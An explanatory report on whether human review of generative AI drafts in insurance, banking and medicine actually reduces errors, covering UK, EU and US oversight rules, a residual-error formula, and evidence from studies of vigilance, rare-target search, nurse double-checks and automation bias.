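# Human review of generative AI in regulated industries: whether it reduces errors, and how to measure it

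## What human oversight means and what regulators ask for

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is any arrangement in which people check, correct, stop or take responsibility for what an AI system does. Banks, insurers, hospitals and law firms that use generative AI (systems that write text on request) often rely on human review, a form of oversight in which a person checks each output before it takes effect. Human review is also called keeping a "human in the loop".

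For example, a home insurer might use a language model to draft a letter about a burst pipe claim. The model reads the claim file and the policy, then drafts a letter saying that the insurer will pay for the kitchen units but not for the floor underneath, because the policy excludes gradual damage. A claims handler reads the draft and clicks "approve". The refusal would be wrong if an endorsement on page nine of the customer's policy restored that cover. Unless the handler noticed the endorsement, the customer would not be paid for the floor.

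The error prevalence is the share of drafts that contain a material error before review. Material errors are those that could cause someone a loss, such as a wrong refusal, and exclude faults such as clumsy sentences. The catch rate is the share of those faulty drafts in which the handler both notices the error and corrects it. The false correction rate is the share of correct drafts that handlers make wrong, for example by refusing the kitchen units as well. The residual error rate is the share of letters that are wrong when sent, whether the handler left an error in or introduced one.

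The insurer's log contains none of these figures, only a name, a time and the word "approved". Review would be nominal if the handler had ninety seconds per letter, no access to the endorsements, or no authority to reverse a refusal, but the log would contain the same entries.

### Where the person sits

Instead of having a handler approve every letter, the insurer could send the letters without prior approval and have a team leader read fifty of them each Friday. Sampling takes far less staff time and can give the insurer an estimate of how often the letters are wrong, which approval records do not provide. But customers whose letters fall outside the sample get no protection until someone acts on the estimate.

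Or the insurer could have one person monitor refusals, complaints and payments on a screen, with the power to switch off the drafting system. That person will notice if refusals double overnight, but not if a single endorsement is misread.

A third option is to let software release the routine letters and send a handler only the exceptions, such as refusals, payments above £10,000, and letters to customers marked as vulnerable in the file. The handler can then catch an error only if the letter meets one of these conditions. A letter that offers £900 to a customer who is owed £9,000 meets none of them, so it goes out without human review.

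Finally, the insurer can name a manager who is accountable for all claims letters, however they are written. She may never read one, but she decides where to use handlers, samples and the off switch, and she bears the consequences if she decides badly. UK financial regulation assigns such duties to named people through the Senior Managers Regime. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) quotes a passage stating that individuals, not firms, remain personally accountable under the regime.

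*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) is the fullest recent British treatment of what role people should have when AI is used. The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, commissioned it from Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director. The review describes five roles. An operator uses AI as a tool. A collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant gives guidance while the AI compares options and recommends. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, and an observer monitors a system that acts continuously within agreed limits. The claims handler is an approver and the person at the screen is an observer. Mills argues that as people move towards the observer role, questions about accuracy and reliance are replaced by harder ones about consent, accountability and redress, because nobody makes the individual decision any more.

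The phrase "human in the loop" can blur these distinctions because it doesn't specify whether the person reads every letter, some letters, or a chart. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February 2026 discussion of how to interpret the term as systems become more autonomous. Members of the consortium, a group of practitioners and academics that the Bank and the FCA convene, considered whether a single approach could fit different sectors. One member warned against sector-specific definitions because AI suppliers sell across sectors.

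### Why generated text is hard to check

People checked the output of machines long before language models. A lender's credit-scoring model gives each applicant a score, and an underwriter decides whether to accept it. Nobody can tell by looking whether 640 is the right score for one applicant, but statisticians can test the model against thousands of past cases, because every score measures the same thing on a fixed scale and the lender knows after two years which borrowers defaulted. The underwriter's remaining job is mostly to spot the unusual applicant whom the model does not fit.

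A letter gives the checker far fewer signs of error, partly because a language model's mistakes are fluent. A junior colleague who has not understood the policy tends to write a vague or muddled paragraph, and an experienced reader learns to slow down there. A language model produces a wrong refusal in the same assured prose as a right one. Mills lists misreading a policy term among the likely consequences of outputs that are plausible but incorrect.

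The task is also open-ended. Many different letters could answer this claim acceptably, so the handler has no single correct answer to compare the draft with. Some of the worst errors are omissions. For example, a letter could contain no false statements but fail to mention that the policy covers a hotel while the kitchen is unusable.

Proper checking also takes time. To find the endorsement, the handler has to open the policy, read the schedule and compare both with the loss adjuster's report, which is most of the work of writing the letter. Suppose, for illustration, that a letter takes twenty minutes to write from scratch and fifteen to check properly, a saving of five minutes. Anyone whose business case allows two minutes per approval is therefore assuming, perhaps without realising it, that the handler will not open the policy. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion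 without enough checking, may shorten the review further.

Mills points out that models may give different answers to similar questions, which matters where firms have to show that they treat customers consistently. Two customers with the same policy and the same burst pipe could get contradictory letters from two handlers who each found their own draft reasonable. However long each handler spends on a draft, only someone who compares the letters will see the inconsistency.

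Still, how hard generated text is to check depends on the task and the error. A reviewer can confirm in seconds whether the sum in the letter matches the one in the payment system, and ordinary software can do it too. A summary is quicker to verify if it links each statement to a page of the file and the reader follows the links. A reviewer may be very good at one kind of check and nearly useless at another within the same letter.

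### Risk before and after a control

In risk management, a control is a measure meant to reduce the likelihood or size of a loss. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls operate, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. For the claims department, inherent risk is roughly how often the drafts are wrong multiplied by the loss a wrong one would cause if every draft went straight to the customer. Review lowers that risk only to the extent that handlers catch the errors that would cause a loss. A handler who fixes forty clumsy sentences but passes one wrongful refusal has barely reduced the risk.

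Auditors assess the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of any control separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if people carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness is whether people did carry it out over some period, and whether it worked. An insurer can argue that its control is well designed by producing a job description, a training course and a screenshot of the approval button, but it needs evidence from real work to show that the control operates effectively.

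Most rules on human oversight describe the qualities and powers of the reviewer, and few require results.

### What the rules require of the person

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring of individuals and for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

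Firms do not yet have to comply with these duties. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates.

The Act does not set a share of errors that a human overseer must catch, or require a test of the overseer. The accuracy figures it requires in Article 15 are for the system. A court may one day read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring proof that the overseer catches errors. Lenders and life and health insurers will have to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. That assessment must describe how they have implemented human oversight, but it does not have to measure that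 oversight. The letter about the burst pipe falls outside the high-risk category because home insurance claims are not on the list.

In data protection law, by contrast, whether a rule applies at all can depend on whether a person is involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but under most of them the person affected can still demand human intervention. A firm can avoid Article 22 by having a person review the decision, but European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token review does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of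 Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 where a lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a person at the lender was involved afterwards.

The UK has put the test into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely open, apart from a duty to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Older guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, comes closest of all these texts to a demand for evidence. Where reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. (Routine agreement is also what one would expect if the system were nearly always right, so the weight falls on the demonstration.)

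Bank supervisors focus first on the model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published Supervisory Statement SS1/23 in 2023 for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it covers generated text. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to reduce the risk from models that fall short. SS1/23 sets no performance threshold for people who review a model's individual outputs. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' reports at the June meeting that generative systems often end up in the high-risk class under frameworks like SS1/23, and a suggestion that firms should be able to take mitigating factors into account.

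In the United States, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the reference document on model risk since 2011, on 17 April 2026. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". (An AI agent uses tools to carry out a series of actions, beyond producing text for a person to use.) A bank has to work out suitable controls for such systems from its general risk management. The guidance is not enforceable, although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. In a parallel bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced that the agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative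 AI.

US banks have no current model risk guidance written for language models, let alone for the people who check them. Two ideas in the new document would still carry over well. The first is "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with enough expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get something changed. A claims handler whose bonus depends on letters per hour is not independent enough. The second idea concerns models whose design relies heavily on expert judgement. The Federal Reserve text recommends a quantitative comparison with real outcomes to evaluate the quality of that judgement. Applying the same idea to reviewers would mean measuring their catch rate.

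The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addresses the gap that Article 14 leaves around home and motor insurance claims in the EU. Its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* of August 2025 tells national supervisors how to apply existing insurance law to AI that is neither prohibited nor high-risk under the AI Act. The opinion expects oversight in proportion to the risk, with defined responsibilities, internal controls and trained staff, throughout the system's life. It also expects insurers to measure the AI system's performance, but it includes no equivalent measure for the human overseer.

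The American counterpart is a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, adopted in December 2023. Many states have since issued it. Under it, insurers should keep a written programme for their AI systems, with controls in proportion to the risk for consumers. In judging that risk, they may consider, among other factors, how much humans are involved in the final decision.

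It is reasonable to treat a system that only drafts letters as less dangerous than one that sends them itself. But an insurer that applies that factor infers a lower residual risk from the existence of a reviewer, then uses the lower figure to justify lighter testing, when fuller testing might have shown whether the reviewer catches anything. The bulletin encourages insurers to verify and test their AI systems for errors, but does not extend this to the handlers who review the output. The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, a set of exhibits that examiners use to collect information on how widely an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, what its high-risk systems do and which data feed them. States began to pilot it in 2026. The tool gives examiners grounds to ask about oversight, but sets no error rate that an insurer's reviewers have to meet.

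Professional rules put the duty on the individual. In the UK, the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* requires doctors to make sure that formal records of their work, including patients' records, are clear and accurate. A doctor who signs a consultation note drafted by an AI system is therefore responsible for its accuracy, however long she spent reviewing it. For American lawyers, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 derives a duty to verify generative AI output from the general duty of competence. How much verification is enough depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts, read by hand, and found them accurate may not need to read the whole set. This example would be useful in many discussions of human review because it bases the amount of review on evidence of the tool's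 accuracy.

### The regulators' doubts

Several officials who supervise these arrangements have begun to say, for different reasons, that having a person in the loop may not be enough or may not be possible.

The Bank of England has published doubts that industry participants raised at three roundtables it held in late 2025, with UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. Several participants argued that traditional validation could not continue in its current form as generative systems multiplied, because tracing how inputs lead to outputs is no longer workable for such complex models. Participants also questioned the idea of a human in the loop for agents, and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems. These are the participants' opinions, not the Bank's. They may be right, but their firms would save money if supervisors accepted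 fewer reviewers.

In February, the Consortium's members debated whether a human in the loop is sufficient for more complex systems. One member thought errors might become so numerous and varied that firms would have to monitor a system's components in real time rather than its outputs. In June, members observed that a human in the loop is widely relied on as a safeguard but is not practical everywhere, and they suggested an alternative, exercises that simulate bad outcomes. At the same meeting, however, a working group presented a case study in which a human in the loop was one of the features that helped make a generative system explainable and transparent.

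The most quoted statement of this doubt comes from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a central bankers' forum on 30 June 2026, Breeden (2026) said that existing frameworks were not designed with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop "for all agent actions is unlikely to be ...". Seers, who covered the speech for Reuters, saw it as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Seers also reported that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had called agents a distinct challenge to human oversight earlier in June.

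Breeden's claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. She was talking about the feasibility of human approval for agents that trade and make payments, which act too fast and in numbers too large for any team of approvers to follow. Her claim is not evidence about whether a handler with fifteen minutes and the policy open catches a wrong refusal.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports a broader objection from executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board. They consider oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and want institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they would have done before the technology arrived. This objection does apply to the claims department. But an institution can assign that responsibility and also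 have a handler review the letters. The manager responsible for claims letters still has to decide whether anyone reads them, and to do that she needs to know what reading them achieves.

Mills comes closest to explaining why human oversight can fail. He says it remains important but is "not a simple safeguard". A reviewer can add judgement and accountability, but the safeguard weakens when reviewers have too much to read, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. He therefore says firms should be able to state what they expect the reviewer to do, what information the reviewer receives, when the reviewer can intervene, how the firm records a challenge and how escalation works. An insurer that can state all of this has a well-designed control, but it still needs other evidence that the control operates in practice.

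The FCA followed on 19 October 2026 with a publication on good and poor practice in AI. It contains 20 short case studies, which the FCA describes as illustrative and non-exhaustive, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises good practice as including meaningful human oversight rather than a box-ticking exercise. The FCA also found firms that had deployed AI tools before setting up governance, so when risks emerged, nobody had a clear route to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) also lists escalation triggers and personally accountable senior managers among the expectations.

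The publication creates no new regulatory expectations. Mondaq's legal commentary on it, *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), advises that a firm with limited AI autonomy and more extensive human involvement may be able to conclude that its use is relatively low risk and that parts of the guidance matter less to it. The NAIC uses the same factor, and it has the same weakness here, because human involvement lowers the risk rating before anyone has shown that it reduces errors.

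Such firms are probably common. A week after the FCA's publication, the Bank and the FCA released a survey in which 86% of 196 respondents reported using AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 respondents that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made. The results describe only the participating firms, not the whole sector. The same article says the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, which could in time produce evidence about human review. A wrongful refusal letter that a handler stops before it is posted is a near miss in the ordinary sense, though few single letters would count as significant. The reports would show some of the errors that reviewers catch, but the errors they miss would not appear until a customer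 complained.

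## How a review step reduces errors, and what earlier human checks showed

A claims department can work out its residual error rate from three other figures. Write p for the error prevalence, c for the catch rate and f for the false correction rate. A share p of all drafts contains a material error, and the handlers leave a fraction 1 − c of those uncorrected. The other drafts, a share 1 − p, are correct, and the handlers spoil a fraction f of them. The residual error rate is therefore:

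p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

If nobody reviewed the letters, the rate would simply be p. Review lowers it only if:

pc > (1 − p)f

Review reduces errors only if the handlers correct more letters than they make wrong. The table shows this calculation for two hypothetical claims departments that each send 10,000 letters a year.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Error prevalence (p) | 5% | 1% |
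| Catch rate (c) | 40% | 25% |
| False correction rate (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Faulty drafts | 500 | 100 |
| Faulty drafts corrected | 200 | 25 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 95 | 99 |
| Wrong letters sent | 395 | 174 |
| Residual error rate | 3.95% | 1.74% |

Review cuts Department A's error rate from 5% to 3.95%. Department B has a better model, but its reviewers raise the error rate from 1% to 1.74%. They spoil about one in 100 correct drafts, and at that rate they would have to catch 99% of the faulty drafts just to keep the error rate at 1%, so asking them to concentrate harder would not solve the problem. It would be easier to stop them from spoiling correct drafts. If they spoiled about one in 400, the error rate would stay at 1% with their current catch rate.

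Department B might still want its handlers to review letters. The formula counts every wrong letter equally, but some errors cost more than others. Review still reduces the total loss, before counting the handlers' pay, if each of the 25 errors they catch would have cost more than about four times as much as each of the 99 they introduce. The formula also leaves out what handlers learn. A handler who notices that the model keeps overlooking endorsements can report it, and fixing the model then lowers p for every later letter.

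### When the model and the reviewer fail on the same cases

Estimating the error rate after review requires the catch rate. The model's error rate and the error rate of handlers working without it are easier to find, but multiplying them is not a substitute. If the model gets 5% of letters wrong and handlers who decide claims without it get 10% wrong, the product is 0.5%. This calculation treats the handlers' 10% error rate as the share of the model's errors they would miss, which it doesn't measure.

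That calculation is valid only if handlers miss 10% of the errors in the drafts the model got wrong. They will probably miss more, because whatever makes a claim hard for the model, such as a badly scanned schedule or an endorsement that contradicts the main policy, often makes it hard for a person too.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 100 are hard. The model gets 40 of the hard claims and 10 of the 900 easy ones wrong, an overall error rate of 5%. Handlers fail on 55% of the hard claims and 5% of the easy ones, which is 10% overall. On average, they miss 22 of the model's 40 errors on hard claims and 0.5 of its 10 errors on easy ones. About 22.5 letters in 1,000 therefore go out wrong, or 2.25%, which is four and a half times the 0.5% obtained by multiplying the two overall error rates. Handlers catch 55% of the model's errors, rather than the 90% their overall error rate suggested.

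More generally, let a be the model's chance of getting a given claim wrong and b the handler's chance of missing the error. The average of a × b across all claims equals the average of a times the average of b, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is positive when the model and the handler tend to do badly on the same claims, and here it adds 1.75 percentage points. It can be negative if an insurer hires a specialist in the claims its model handles badly, and multiplying the two averages will then overstate the errors that remain.

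Multiplication also ignores the letters that handlers make worse, and it uses an error rate from deciding claims to predict how well people check someone else's decision, which is a different task.

Psychologists have some evidence that misses cluster on particular targets. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, participants searched the same displays twice. In one type of display, they missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance predicted (12.8% against 6.8%), but in another type, double misses were no more common than chance predicted. Both results concern one person searching twice, so they are only indirect evidence about a model and its reviewer.

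### Watching a machine that usually works

Catch rates also depend on the job that automation leaves for the person. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and without practice they lose the skill to take over. Bainbridge added that if a computer has the job because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions.

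In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth measured how watchfulness declines over time, in research on radar operators for the Royal Air Force. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move in steps around a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more double steps.

The double step of the clock hand in Mackworth's experiment is gone in a second, whereas a draft letter stays on the screen until the handler approves it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a paper on how people read scans, similarly distinguishes vigilance experiments, in which signals appear briefly, from screening, in which the expert decides when to move on to the next image. Vigilance decline is therefore a more direct concern for the person who monitors refusals and payments on a chart than for the handler who approves letters.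 A handler on the two-hundredth letter of the day may also be tired, but Mackworth's experiment does not show how many errors that causes.

There is a little evidence for the loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The share of their colonoscopies without AI that found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% in the three months before their centres introduced an AI detection tool to 22.4% in the three months after. Different patients or the time of year could explain the drop, so Sánchez treats it as an early signal. If the loss is real, a claims department that stops writing its own letters may gradually have fewer people who can tell when one is wrong.

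### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with no time limit on the search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested this because airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are almost never present. Volunteers searched for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they were also much quicker to answer that there was no tool.

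The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, gradually enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the same cancers. The readers were therefore capable of finding most of the cancers missed in the clinic. All six found seven of the 15 missed cancers in the later session, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

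Besides prevalence, the settings differed in that one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have weakened the effect they found. False alarms changed in the opposite direction, with readers flagging 20% of the healthy mammograms in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

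The frequency of each type of error may matter as well as the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a handler who corrects a wrong sum every day might still be poor at noticing an overlooked endorsement that turns up once in a thousand letters.

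People do not always miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many of the misses were hasty answers, and that they largely disappeared when people could correct themselves. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often, even when they could correct their answers. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

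Attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have often failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that did not work, including a forced delay before answering and live eye-tracker feedback showing which parts of the display the person had not looked at. Studies of adding a second searcher have had mixed results. Becker's team had more success when it mixed in extra displays that contained a known target and gave feedback after each one. Students then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays. In a follow-up with two kinds of target, the benefit went mainly to the kind that appeared most often in the extra displays. A firm that plants known errors in its reviewers' work may therefore improve detection mainly for the kinds of error it plants most often.

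The catch rate c tends to fall when p falls, so a better model can shrink both factors in the benefit of review, pc. That is why Department B has a lower catch rate than Department A. Department B's false correction rate might also be lower, if handlers who expect few errors leave more correct drafts alone, and review could then do less harm than the table shows. A firm that measures its handlers' catch rate and then installs a better model has to measure again.

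### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have long used a check that resembles human review of AI output. Before a nurse gives a high-risk medicine, a second nurse confirms the patient, drug and dose. Children's hospitals often do this for many other medicines too. If the check is independent, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. If it is primed, the first nurse gives the answer and asks the second to agree, for example by holding up a syringe and saying that it contains two millilitres.

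In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues sent observers to follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a paediatric hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these, an independent check for 1.0%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

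Double-checked doses in this group did not have detectably fewer errors. Their odds of an error were 0.89 times those of doses without a complete double check (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), which is compatible with a worthwhile reduction, no effect, or a modest increase. Only 36 doses had an independent check, too few to show whether independent checks reduce errors. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

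A double check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error in those 416 were 0.71 times the odds in the doses that were not double-checked (0.54 to 0.95). Nurses who ask for a second opinion may have a specific doubt that the check resolves, or they may be more careful anyway. An observational study cannot separate these explanations.

Koyama and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant association, and one measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 looked at harm to patients. The reviewers concluded there was insufficient evidence that double checks were more effective than single checks.

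Although the evidence is insufficient to settle the question, some studies suggest that double-checking reduces medication errors. The largest trial, on three Australian geriatric wards, found 2.12 errors per thousand doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. However, errors fell on all three wards during the trial, and the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, a third of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the others, but the difference could be due to chance, and the two groups handled different drugs. The pairs also found errors more often when their checks were independent than when they were primed.

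The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient safety organisation, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, agreeing that good studies were scarce but defending independent double checks as long as hospitals choose carefully where to use them. That position fits the evidence fairly well. The studies undermine the assumption that a required second signature means a second person worked out the answer.

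*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a more recent systematic review, warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. It lists common obstacles, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. A hospital's record of two signatures has the same weakness as the insurer's log of approvals.

Even a check that covers the right item can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, teams made 29 medicine ordering or preparation errors that a double check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where nurses had checked the faulty step and approved it. These were simulated emergencies, and any check is least effective in an emergency.

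In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff looked for planted hazards in a simulated opioid administration. Only 55% identified a documented allergy and 63% an expired drug, yet 95% drew up the correct volume. The median participant completed one of the seven items on the double-check list. Doctors were more likely to notice the allergy, and nurses and healthcare assistants were more diligent about the expiry date. A single catch rate for all reviewers would hide these differences between tasks and professions.

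### Accepting a machine's answer

In a primed check, the second nurse hears a colleague's answer first. When the first answer comes from a machine, the danger is automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it among doctors using decision-support software.

In a much-cited 2023 study, which Sánchez describes in detail, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested, but the product was fictitious and the researchers had chosen the categories. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

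Readers at every level of experience chose the right category for mammograms much less often when the suggestion was wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

The experiment shows that skilled people can defer to a wrong suggestion, but it cannot supply a catch rate for any current system. The suggestions' error rate of 12 in 40 was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how the same readers would have done with no suggestion. It is hard to say which way the artificial error rate biased the result. Readers had more chances to become suspicious than they would have in practice, but they had also just seen ten correct suggestions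 in a row.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a different pattern among experts. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the affected scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the false annotations and 23.3% of the time with them. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both conditions. With so few readers, the experiment is weak evidence that expertise fully protects against automation bias, but it suggests that the size of the effect varies with the task.

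Readers can also rely too much on the absence of an AI prompt. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary screening. The closest equivalent in the claims department is a draft that omits hotel costs, so the handler sees no statement about them to check.

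AI support may also change how long people look. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports that average reading time fell from 21 seconds per exam to 13 with AI support. Sensitivity fell by 7%, while specificity, the share of healthy exams that readers correctly passed, rose by 28%. In the formula's terms, this AI led readers to catch fewer errors but also to spoil fewer correct drafts. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common cancer is, and this set of exams contained far more cancers than real screening does.

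These problems may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Automation bias and the weakness of primed checks may therefore both arise because people who have already seen an answer find it harder to reach a different one.

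### From mammograms and medicines to drafted letters

The residual error formula applies unchanged to letters because it assumes nothing about how the handler reads. The effects of priming probably carry over too, since a handler who opens the draft before the claim file sees the answer before the evidence. The equivalent of an independent check would be to decide the claim from the file first and then compare the draft, but this would use up most of the time the draft was meant to save.

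However, the medication studies are a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Westbrook and colleagues compared two nurses with one, so a trained person had checked even the single-checked doses. If a handler doesn't review a letter, usually nobody does. A first human check could well achieve more than a second one, so the weak results for double-checking do not show that reviewing AI drafts is useless.

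The rare-target experiments also differ from letter review in that searchers knew what they were looking for and needed only the picture to find it. A wrong letter may contain no visible fault, which could make errors harder to catch than cancers on a mammogram. But a handler with the policy open can settle a doubt about an endorsement with near certainty, while a radiologist may still be unsure after a long look. Errors in generated drafts may also be much more common than one in a hundred, in which case rarity would matter less.

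Fluent text could make automation bias worse. Sánchez considers it plausible that confident prose conveys more certainty than the output deserves, but notes that none of the studies in the review tested this directly. Sánchez also hypothesizes that a written diagnosis is harder to check than a flagged spot on a scan. A radiologist can verify the spot by looking at it, but a doctor verifying a written diagnosis has to do much the same reasoning as to reach one. If so, the wrong refusal would be harder for a handler to catch than an error in the sum in the same letter. Estimating how often handlers catch each kind of error would require experiments in which people review text from a language model that contains known errors.

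## Experiments that plant errors in AI output

To calculate a catch rate, someone has to know which drafts contained errors, including those the reviewer approved. Nobody knows this in ordinary work, so a claims department that wants to count its missed errors has to pay a second person to redo the work, and that person may miss the same errors. Researchers avoid this problem by planting known errors in AI output, giving it to reviewers, and checking which errors they miss.

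When reviewers edit a draft, the catch rate is the share of planted errors that are gone from the final version. Some experimenters instead give one group sound advice and another group flawed advice, then compare their decisions. This measures the damage that flawed advice does, but it does not give a catch rate, because a person can reach the right decision without noticing that the advice was wrong, or without reading it.

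### Faulty replies to patients

The published experiment closest to the claims handler's job comes from primary care. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (April 2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 practising physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area to answer 18 patient messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI-generated reply that the physician could edit before sending.

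Four of the 18 drafts contained a significant error, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated guidance on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

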